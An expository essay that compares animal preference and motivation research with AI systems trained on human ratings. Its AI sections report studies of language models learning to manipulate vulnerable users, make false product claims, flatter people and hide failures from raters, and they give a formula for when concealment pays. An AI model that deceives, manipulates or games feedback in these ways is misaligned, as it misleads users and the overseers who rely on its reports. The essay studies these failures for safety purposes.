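A system that plans three or more steps ahead gets a higher score by turning Bob into someone who is easier to please. It chooses the actions with the highest total score, so it can change Bob without intending him any harm or having any view about conspiracies.

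The obvious repair is to choose whose preferences count. Suppose each version of Bob applies his own scores to all of the first three steps:

| Who judges all three steps | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues match these rules to methods that developers use. Recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time resemble the middle row, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Standard RLHF resembles the bottom row, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. This rewards a model for winning approval by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

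Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him in this case, but would work badly if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system first encountered him. The system would then try to keep him one, even if he began to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet but would hate the life. A system that judged everything by his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one while he was miserable.

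Planning over fewer steps can remove the incentive to influence Bob, since showing him conspiracy theories yields no net gain within two steps. But it can create other problems, such as encouraging clickbait, which raises a user's immediate engagement and then erodes their trust. Only a system that plans further ahead would take that loss of trust into account. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

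Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either permits influence people might not want or is too cautious to be useful. Their most careful proposal allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. In Bob's case, the system could only do nothing.

It would also rule out some good influences. The numbers in Bob's example could equally apply to a tutor who makes a reluctant student read a novel, after which the student loves novels. Most people would approve of the tutor, but because of details that the numbers leave out. The gestation-stall pig presents the same difficulty, since we can't tell from her choices whether people have improved her life or merely made her easier to keep. Carroll and colleagues do not discuss animal breeding, so the comparison with the pig is an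 inference.

Both fields also lack a neutral starting point. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how a person's preferences would have developed without the AI system, but nobody knows what those preferences would be for someone who has used recommender systems since childhood. Franks faces the same problem in deciding how to house a little-studied species, such as a box turtle, so that its preferences count as normal.

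### Models trained on user feedback

To test whether a real training process would find the tactic that the mathematics rewards, Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming the feedback, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an average across all users would look reassuring. Further safety training, or using another AI model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings and backfired in others.

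This experiment is two years old, and its vulnerable users were simulated. It also concerns a somewhat different problem from Bob's, because a model can get a thumbs-up by deceiving someone about whether it has helped them, without changing what they want. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update differs in the same way, since people can enjoy flattery without acquiring a new preference.

A more recent study, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), tested real people's beliefs. In it, 3,996 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower people's belief in the theory. People whose model argued for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative,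 and reported more trust in AI, than people whose model argued against it.

Developers might train on ratings like these, which were higher for the model that misled people. Such training might produce something like the system in Bob's example, though Costello and colleagues gave the model its goal directly rather than training it on the ratings. More encouragingly, they found that later corrections reversed the effect, and that telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened it. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

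### How far chatbots change people's minds

AI models can persuade people in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other people across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts had chosen their topics, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Their main advantage seems to have been how quickly they could supply information. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

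*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the change in opinion from a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

People in these experiments had been assigned to a conversation with a persuasive model. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

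- For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- The person used an unmodified chatbot.
- The person used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects seen in studies have not appeared in the real world.

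This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily change people's politics by slipping arguments into ordinary conversations. It is less informative about the problem Carroll and colleagues describe. The covert chatbot followed a fixed plan to argue against one opinion, whereas a system trained on feedback could try many approaches and keep whichever raised its score. It would also have more opportunity to influence what people want from the chatbot itself, because that comes up in every conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warmer chatbot left people more inclined to seek AI companionship. An average shift of one point is also compatible with a much larger effect on a few people, like the vulnerable 2% in Williams and Carroll's simulations.

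The experiment also compared the covert chatbot with an ordinary one, so it measured the effect of adding hidden arguments. If ordinary chatbots already influence their users' opinions, that influence would have been present in both groups and cancelled out. Detecting it would require a comparison with a group that did not use a chatbot, which Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence calls for.

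The open conversation had by far the larger effect, but a larger effect is not necessarily more worrying. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. People may learn something from an open argument, but they have no chance to object when a chatbot covertly shifts their opinion, even by one point. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need to know what the chatbot told people and whether it was true, as well as how far their opinions moved.

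## Choices that go against the chooser's own interests

Animals and people can choose badly even when nobody has shaped their preferences. Fraser and Matthews describe two ways this happens to animals. An animal may not weigh what will happen later against what it wants now. Or it may be unable to sense what will harm it, or may sense it without connecting it to the harm. An animal that ignores the future might choose better if the consequences came sooner, but that would not help an animal that never perceives the danger.

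### Hens that go back into the trap

A trap-nest is a nest box whose door shuts behind the hen, so that a breeder can record which bird laid which egg. Hens keep using these nests even though they can't leave until a handler lets them out, and may spend several hours after laying without food, water or company. Duncan gave this example in 1978, in one of the first critiques of preference testing.

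The hen may return because she doesn't mind being shut in, or because she minds but wants a nest more. Duncan suggested that she may instead act on what she wants as she enters, without considering the confinement that follows. Duncan wrote that we cannot expect animals to weigh long-term consequences as people would, and cited growing evidence that they prefer an immediate reward to an equal or larger one later.

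Fraser and Matthews use the trap-nest as an illustration rather than an experiment, and they report no measurements of how the hens felt. Researchers could narrow down the explanations with a choice test that puts a trap-nest beside an identical nest that stays open. A hen that minds the confinement and foresees it should learn to use the open nest. If she uses both equally, she either doesn't mind the confinement or doesn't foresee it, and the researchers would need some other sign of distress to tell which.

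### Dangers that animals cannot sense or connect

Many species of fish swim away from copper pollution, but they generally fail to avoid phenol or selenium, even at levels that seriously damage or kill them. Fraser and Matthews presume that the fish never evolved the ability to detect these substances. Given a choice between clean water and water with phenol, such fish would show no preference. A researcher who knew nothing about phenol could conclude that it was harmless, and testing more fish would only make the researcher more confident.

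Rats quickly learn to avoid a poisoned food that has a distinctive flavour, but not one that differs only in colour or pellet size. They can presumably see the difference, but they do not readily connect feeling ill with how the food looked. So researchers need to check both that an animal can tell two options apart and that it can learn which one made it ill.

### Sows and rubber mats

An animal may also fail to work for something that would help it. Pigs in intensive housing rest for about 80% of the day, often on concrete, and rubber mats are a cheap way to soften the floor. Elmore, Garner and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Rubber Mats on the Health, Behavior and Welfare*, compared 128 sows in groups of four, half with mats in their feeding stalls and half with bare concrete. After ten days, the sows with mats had fewer skin lesions, though they were no less lame. They spent 49%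 of their time resting in the stalls, compared with 24% for the sows on bare concrete.

The sows also changed posture in the stalls about twice as often, which the researchers took as a possible sign of less pain or less slipping. But they rested there for about twice as long, which may explain most of the difference. A longer study, *Longitudinal study of the effect of rubber slat mats*, found that mats reduced the risk of lameness and limb lesions but increased the risk of claw lesions. The mats seem to help sows on balance, despite some harm to their claws.

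Elmore, Garner and colleagues (2012), in *If You Knew What Was Good For You!*, then tested whether sows in barren stalls would work for a mat. The sows pressed a panel with their snouts to get extra food, a rubber mat, a cotton rope or an empty trough. The number of presses required kept rising, and the researchers measured each sow's motivation by the highest number she completed. The sows worked hardest for food and were quickest to start pressing for it. Their motivation for the mat did not differ detectably from their motivation for the empty trough.

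Sows did choose a rubber mat when they could walk to it and lie down on it, although the title suggests that they did not know what was good for them. The experiment was one of a series on 120 sows, and *The Value of Environmental Enrichments to Gestating Sows* (Elmore, Garner and colleagues, 2011) reports that in another part of the series, sows in a group pen preferred resting on a mat to resting elsewhere.

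A companion experiment, *Differing results for motivation tests and measures of resource use* (Elmore, Garner and colleagues, 2012), shows how much the method can matter. The researchers tested 32 sows housed in stalls, eight for each of four resources. The number of presses required to get the resource started at one, went up to ten, and then rose by about half each day, to a maximum of 912. A sow had an hour a day to complete the presses and could then keep the resource for up to 23 hours.

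| Resource | Average presses | Share of time spent interacting with it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra food | 463 | 3.3% |
| Compost in a trough | 197 | 5.8% |
| Straw in a rack | 105 | 18.0% |
| Empty trough | 60 | 2.8% |

The sows did not reliably work harder for straw than for an empty trough, but once they had straw, they used it much more than anything else. A researcher who counted only presses would have concluded that straw had little value to them.

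This does not fully explain the mat result, because the stalled sows' behaviour did not differ between the mat and the other resources either. But a sow in a narrow stall has little choice about where to lie, so her resting there is weak evidence of whether she likes the mat. The mats might still have helped the stalled sows that didn't work to get them. The two health studies used sows kept in groups, but Elmore and colleagues also cite earlier findings that sows with mats around the time they gave birth spent more time lying down, had lesions that healed faster and slipped less.

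Franks cites the mat study as evidence that animals do not always work for things that benefit them, and adds that some questions are harder to ask than others. For example, asking a zebrafish whether it wants to be healthy is much harder than asking whether it wants bloodworms. Asking a sow whether she wants a mat may also have been hard. Food rewards her as soon as she eats it, but the comfort of a mat builds up over hours of lying down, so she may find it harder to connect that comfort with pressing a panel.

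### Offering choices an animal can make well

Natural selection should give a wild animal preferences that keep it healthy in the kind of environment where its species evolved. Fraser and Matthews therefore suggest that preference tests offer the kinds of choices that the species probably evolved to make and that the individual is used to making. For example, a test of whether rats can avoid a poisoned food should let them identify it by flavour rather than colour. Walking to a comfortable place to rest also meets this standard better than pressing a panel for a mat, and the walking test gave the result that better fits the health evidence.

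The safeguard works less well for the trap-nest. Choosing a nest is one of the most natural decisions a hen makes, and only the door is new to her species. Researchers therefore have to check that both the options and their consequences are natural. The safeguard also rules out using preference tests for many questions that farmers need to answer, such as whether a new feed additive or an odourless gas is safe. Farmers need other evidence for those.

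There is also a case for respecting choices that harm an animal's health. Fraser and Matthews presume that an animal's preferences are closely linked to how it feels when it chooses. A fish in contaminated water may feel fine for some time. Dogs enjoy chocolate, which is poisonous to them. Someone who thinks that welfare consists only of feelings could argue that these choices still serve the animal, at least until it feels ill.

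That argument is strongest when the animal will never feel the harm, or when preventing the harm would distress it more than the harm itself. For example, a hen kept away from every nest might be more miserable than a hen shut inside one. This doesn't justify the trap-nest, because an open nest would satisfy her without confining her for hours. Poisoning, too, usually feels bad eventually. In most of these cases, the animal's feelings now conflict with its feelings later, and its choice is evidence only about its feelings now.

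### Rating advice before and after following it

People can think about the future far better than hens can, but someone who rates a chatbot's advice immediately still has to guess how it will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when a chatbot learns from those guesses. They define the value of advice by what happens after the person acts on it:

U = Σ γ<sup>t</sup> r(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>; θ)

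Here s<sub>t</sub> is the situation at step t, a<sub>t</sub> is what the person does, θ is the person's preferences, r is how good that step is for them, and γ sets how much weight later steps get. An immediate rating reflects the value the person expects, which depends on what they believe, so the chatbot can raise it by giving better advice or by making the person too optimistic.

In the experiments, a shopper scores −1 for buying a product that lacks a feature they need and 0 for buying nothing. Buying a suitable product scores up to 1, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable one. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest chatbot says so, and the shopper buys nothing and scores 0. A dishonest chatbot convinces the shopper that the cheapest television is 90% likely to have 8K. The shopper now expects a value of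 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so an immediate rating would favour the dishonest chatbot, even though the purchase will actually score −1.

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to show raters a simulated outcome before they rate. The outcome comes from a separate prediction that doesn't use the conversation, so the chatbot cannot improve it by exaggerating.

In the main experiments, small Llama models were trained as shopping assistants. A larger model played the shopper, rated the assistant and simulated the outcomes. Only the assistant could see the products' features. When training used immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the advice fell below zero. One assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When training used hindsight ratings, satisfaction and real value rose together.

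The researchers then tested two finished assistants with 200 people, half using each one. Each participant received a requirement, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
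|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, people rated the two assistants almost equally. A developer who compared them on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that gave much better advice.

This is good evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reveal bad advice, but the only harm it measured was a poor choice in a shopping exercise. Buyers received a message about one feature of the product instead of living with the wrong television for months. People who bought nothing received no new information, so an assistant that talked someone out of a suitable product could keep its good rating. AI models also supplied the ratings used in training, and people might have been harder or easier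 to mislead than the models were.

Simulated hindsight also covers only the consequences that the model can predict. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need to become more adaptive when advice plays out over many stages.

A hen in a trap-nest experiences the real consequences each time and still goes back. The shoppers did better partly because the researchers asked them again once they knew the outcome, and because one clear fact showed whether the advice had been right. Someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may not know for years whether it was good, and may never know how much it affected what happened. The comparison with animals is an inference that Liang and colleagues do not make.

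### Raters who see only part of the work

In the shopping exercise, hindsight worked because it revealed the hidden feature, but often nothing reveals what a rater has missed. An AI system might take hundreds of steps to write a program and then give the rater a short report. The rater can reward only what the report shows, so training favours work that looks good in the report.

Whether hiding a failure pays depends on how often raters catch it. Suppose apparent success earns the system 1 point, an admitted failure earns 0, and a failure it tried to hide costs c points if the rater notices. If the rater notices a proportion d of hidden failures, hiding one earns an average of

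(1 − d) − dc

Hiding a failure raises the system's expected score whenever d, the chance that the rater catches it, is less than 1/(1 + c), where c is the penalty in points for being caught. With no penalty, hiding is advantageous unless the rater catches every case. To remove the advantage, the rater has to catch at least half of the cases if the penalty is 1 point, and at least a fifth if it is 4 points. Training can therefore teach a system to hide failures even if the system has no intention to deceive.

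Researchers had identified this problem by 2024. Liang and colleagues cite theoretical work from that year by Lang and colleagues, which suggested that RLHF could teach deceptive behaviour when people cannot fully observe what an AI system does. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024) as early evidence that language models learn to earn rewards in unintended ways. In the more recent case of the shopping assistants, shoppers could not see the products' features, and the assistants trained on immediate ratings made false claims about them.

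Adding more raters would not solve this, just as testing more fish would not reveal the danger of phenol. A thousand people who read the same misleading report can all miss the same failure. Letting raters inspect and run the program would help more, much like measuring the phenol in the water instead of relying on where the fish swim.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

The best-known case of users approving a harmful change in their feedback is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions.

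Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company relied on the favourable user data and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

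The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably contributed, but OpenAI's account does not isolate their effect. The update also included changes to the model's memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI still considers thumb ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is less informative, because people may give one to an answer just because it agrees with them.

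OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This explanation describes a failure to weigh later consequences. Some users may also have resembled the rats with the coloured food, seeing the flattery but not connecting it with the decisions it encouraged. OpenAI published no evidence that would distinguish the two explanations.

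OpenAI raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but it did not report how many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users the update had hurt or how badly. The episode does show that an update can do well in ratings and user trials and still be one that the company soon judges unacceptable. OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good.

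### Ratings of conversations that may disempower people

Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions have since looked for similar problems in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks:

- The conversation could give the person false beliefs, for example by confirming that strangers are spying on them.
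- The person hands moral judgements over to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The person hands over actions that express their values, for example by sending messages to a partner exactly as the chatbot wrote them.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

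Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three risks, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

When a conversation contained signs that the harm had happened, the ratings differed by the kind of harm. They were still above average when people appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when people appeared to have acted or made judgements against their own values. This difference is partly built into the method, because the researchers often identified such actions from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". People who expressed regret had noticed that something was wrong. Those who had adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them, so they had no more reason to complain than a fish that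 cannot detect phenol has to avoid it.

The finding does not show that people gave a thumbs-up because a conversation was disempowering. The researchers could not see how the same person would have rated a different answer. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so someone in distress might have given a thumbs-up out of gratitude for useful help, even though the conversation also contained a risk. People also choose whether to leave a rating, so those who do may differ from other users.

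The study also doesn't measure most of the actual harm. In the December sample, about 0.048% of conversations showed signs that someone had adopted false beliefs, and 0.018% showed signs that someone had acted against their own values. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation separately. Someone who sends a message and regrets it a week later may never tell the chatbot.

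Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would encourage these behaviours. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. The share of disempowering answers it picked did not change substantially when it had more to choose from. This is less worrying than the thumb ratings, but training on such a reward model may not correct the problem. The result is imprecise because the AI model that labelled the answers sometimes classified identical advice differently depending on whether it ended with a phrase like "but you know best".

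Some people who gave a thumbs-up may have been right to do so. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting desire to defer to others, and they do not consider deference harmful in itself. Someone who dreads writing a difficult message may be glad to let a chatbot write it and never regret sending it. A developer would need to ask users again later, as Liang and colleagues did with their shoppers, to distinguish that person from someone who will wish they had written the message themselves.

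## What reward-inference algorithms recover from animal behaviour

A hen that returns to a trap-nest may not mind being shut in, or she may mind it but fail to think ahead. Explaining her behaviour therefore requires assumptions about both what she wants and how she decides. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from a record of behaviour, makes both assumptions explicit. It can work from ordinary movement, so the animal doesn't have to press levers or push weighted doors.

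Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and trains a system to maximize it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. They hoped to help machines learn skills from experts and to discover what reward a "natural system" is pursuing. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples of such systems.

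### From movements to rewards

For a mouse in a maze, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Researchers record the mouse's position (its state) and its next move (its action), over and over.
2. They work out where each move leads.
3. They assume a rule for how the mouse turns rewards into moves.
4. They search for the reward function that makes the recorded moves most likely.

The usual rule for the third step is a noisy choice:

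P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ<sub>b</sub> exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the mouse can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The sum covers every action b available in state s, and σ sets how noisy the choices are. With two actions and σ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with expected future reward in place of scores.

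Suppose a mouse comes to a single junction with water on the left and nothing on the right. If water is worth 3 and σ, the randomness in the mouse's choices, is 1, it turns left 95% of the time. If σ is 3, it turns left 73% of the time, the same as if water were worth 1 and σ were 1. We therefore can't tell from these choices alone whether the mouse wants water badly but chooses carelessly, or wants it mildly and chooses carefully.

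Researchers also disagree about what the noise is. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists reached the same formula by assuming that people always choose their best option, but that an observer cannot see all their reasons. Some AI methods instead treat the variation in choices as error. A mouse that occasionally turns right may therefore have made a mistake, or it may have had a reason the observer cannot see.

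### One behaviour, several goals

Now suppose the mouse turns left every time. At least four explanations fit:

| What the mouse wants | How it decides |
|---|---|
| Water | It takes the best option. |
| To avoid water | It takes the worst option. |
| To turn left, whatever is there | It takes the best option. |
| Nothing | It turns left regardless of reward. |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any individual's behaviour, taken alone, rules out no reward function if nothing is known about how rational the individual is. The paper describes an individual as a reward function and a "planner" that turns rewards into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

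When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a couple of minus signs, so "the animal wants water and chooses well" is about as simple as "the animal hates water and chooses badly". The explanation with no goals may be simpler than either because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour.

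A realistic account of a person would be much longer. It would have to specify the size of every bias and explain details such as why irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect what they will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account would be longer but do not prove it. Their measure of simplicity depends somewhat on the programming language, but their point about minus signs holds in any reasonable language.

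Nobody seriously believes in a mouse that dreads water but always reaches it by mistake, because we assume that wanting something normally leads an animal towards it. That is a good assumption, but it doesn't come from the record of the mouse's turns. Natural selection wouldn't rule out such a mouse either, since the mouse would drink as much as any other and survive just as well. Less extreme mistakes, like the hen's possible failure to foresee her confinement, are harder to dismiss.

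A reward function can also fit behaviour perfectly without explaining it. Rawat and Rust give the example of setting each action's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the individual takes it. For a mouse that turns left 95% of the time, turning left gets −0.05 and turning right gets −3.0, and a model with these rewards reproduces the mouse's behaviour exactly. If researchers moved the water to the right and let the mouse find it, the model would still predict 95% left turns, but a thirsty mouse would presumably start turning right more often.

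Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a machine can perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. That may be enough for a robot copying a skilled driver, but a welfare scientist deciding what to put in a cage needs to know the animal's goal.

### Mistaken beliefs that look like preferences

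In the earlier example, water is worth 3 to the mouse. Researchers move the water to the right-hand arm, but the mouse is still 90% sure that the water is on the left. It therefore expects 2.7 from turning left and 0.3 from turning right. The difference is 2.4, so with σ at 1 the mouse turns left about 92% of the time.

An algorithm that wrongly assumes the mouse knows where the water is will estimate that water is worth −2.4 to it, a strong aversion, even though the mouse strongly wants water. Recording more turns will only make the wrong estimate more precise.

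Some methods estimate beliefs along with rewards. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) does this for simulated agents catching fireflies in virtual reality, a task neuroscientists have used. But estimating more unknowns from the same behaviour makes the identification problem harder unless something else is already known.

When payoffs are known, behaviour can reveal beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, who can reasonably be assumed to want to win. Given that assumption, where the players aim their serves shows what they believe about their chances.

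Researchers can also assume the values of some rewards. A maze with 127 places and four possible actions at each has 508 rewards to estimate, but there are only 381 independent choice probabilities, because the probabilities at each place must add up to one. Assuming the reward for one action at each place leaves 381 rewards to estimate. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed rewards are wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while the estimated rewards are false.

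A third approach is to watch the same individual in different surroundings. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can make it possible to identify rewards up to a constant. Moving the water is a simple version of this. If the mouse follows the water once it has learned the change, it probably wasn't turning left for its own sake.

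This helps only if researchers have the decision rule roughly right. A mouse that hated water and always took its worst option would also follow the water from arm to arm. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that researchers have to combine observation with "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. They point out that people often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

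### Thirsty mice in a maze

Making an animal thirsty gives researchers some independent knowledge of what it wants. Rosenberg and colleagues restricted water for one of two groups of ten mice, then let both groups move freely through a dark maze for seven hours. The maze had 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, with the home cage at the entrance and a water port at one dead end. The port gave the thirsty mice a drink at most once every 90 seconds.

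A single fixed goal describes such a mouse badly, because it may look for water, drink and then head home. Newer methods let the goal change partway along a path. They alternate between two calculations until the results settle:

- **Which goal was active?** The algorithm estimates how likely each goal is to explain each move. If two goals were equally likely beforehand, and one gives the move a probability of 80% and the other 20%, there is an 80% chance that the first was active.
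- **What does each goal reward?** The algorithm re-estimates each reward function, giving most weight to the moves that probably belong to it.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) analysed the two groups separately. In the thirsty mice, it found one goal that led directly to the water port and another that led back to the entrance. The water goal was most likely at the start of a path and then became less likely. The other group also had a goal of returning to the entrance, but its second goal was to keep wandering through the maze.

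Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, analysed the thirsty mice again and reported three goals.

| | 2023 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| Paths analysed | 200 from thirsty mice and 207 from the others | 238 from thirsty mice, each 500 steps long |
| What affects a change of goal | Only the current goal | The path so far |
| Number of goals | Two in each group | Three |
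| Researchers' names for them | "Thirsty" and "tired"; "exploring" and "tired" | "Water", "home" and "explore" |
| Prediction of new paths | Better than an earlier method with gradually changing goals | −0.65, compared with −0.73 for a 2025 method |

The last row shows average log-likelihoods, where higher (less negative) is better. If these are averages per move, −0.65 corresponds to a probability of about 52% for the mouse's actual move, and −0.73 to about 48%. Random guessing among four actions would give 25%.

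These results do not show how much the 2026 method improved on the 2023 one, because the two studies prepared the paths differently. Sheng and colleagues compared the methods directly only in a simulation, where an agent became more likely to give up on its destination each time it ran into a barrier. The newer method recovered both of the agent's goals slightly better on average, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

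The scores may also overstate the newer method's accuracy. In the maze analysis, the network that estimates the mouse's current goal takes its current move as an input. If the published score uses those estimates, the model has partial access to the move it is supposed to predict.

### How many goals, and who names them

Zhu and colleagues fitted models with one to four goals and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, which favours models that fit the data well with few parameters. The two-goal model scored best in each group.

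Sheng and colleagues chose three for less formal reasons. The task has two obvious events, reaching the water and returning home, and they took exploration to be the third goal. Using three also let them compare their results with the 2025 method's. They say that the improvement in prediction levels off from four goals, but their own figures keep improving:

| Number of goals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
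|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on new paths | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |

The gains from adding goals do get smaller, and Sheng and colleagues argue that too many goals break paths into fragments nobody can interpret. That is a sensible reason to stop at three, but it doesn't establish how many motives a mouse has. They also penalised rapid changes of goal in the maze analysis, so the model partly assumes that a mouse sticks with a goal for a while.

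The algorithms receive no labels and produce numbered reward functions, which the researchers then name. Zhu and colleagues called returning to the entrance "tired", while Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, write that mice return to the home cage for shelter. A tired mouse seeking rest and a frightened mouse seeking safety would take the same route home.

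"Exploring" is even less certain because it has no destination. Both maze methods calculate the value of a move as if the mouse knew where every turn led. A thirsty mouse that hasn't found the port, or is looking for a second one, would wander too. The algorithm might then infer a separate desire to explore from a mouse that wanted water and didn't know where to find it.

The same ambiguity arises in another experiment that Zhu and colleagues analysed. Nine mice chose between two spouts, and the one that gave water changed from time to time. The statistics supported either two or three goals, and the researchers chose three because they were easier to interpret biologically. They called one of these goals "disengaged" because, after a failure, the mice chose between the spouts at random. But a mouse that failed to get water might instead be unsure whether the spouts had switched.

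The best evidence that these algorithms detect a real motive is that Zhu and colleagues found a goal centred on the water port in the mice that were short of water, but not in the other mice in the maze. The experimenters had created the difference in thirst, so it does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the paths. However, the researchers knew where the water was, which made the goal easy to recognise. The result is weaker evidence of how well the method would find a want that nobody had thought of.

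Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the mice's true rewards are unknown. As an "effective ground truth", they used reward maps from an earlier kind of analysis, because those maps reproduced the observed behaviour. They compared both these maps and their own results with an idealised version in which water-seeking mice valued only the port and home-seeking mice valued only the cage. Both correlations were about 0.4. The results of both methods therefore fit the obvious interpretation moderately well, but their agreement with each other is weak confirmation because both were inferred from the same movements.

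### Comparing inferred rewards with dopamine

A brain measurement could provide a check independent of the animal's movements. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) used recordings of mice moving freely in an arena where they could earn no food or water. An earlier team had divided the behaviour into short units, or "syllables", such as grooming and sniffing, and measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in movement and habit.

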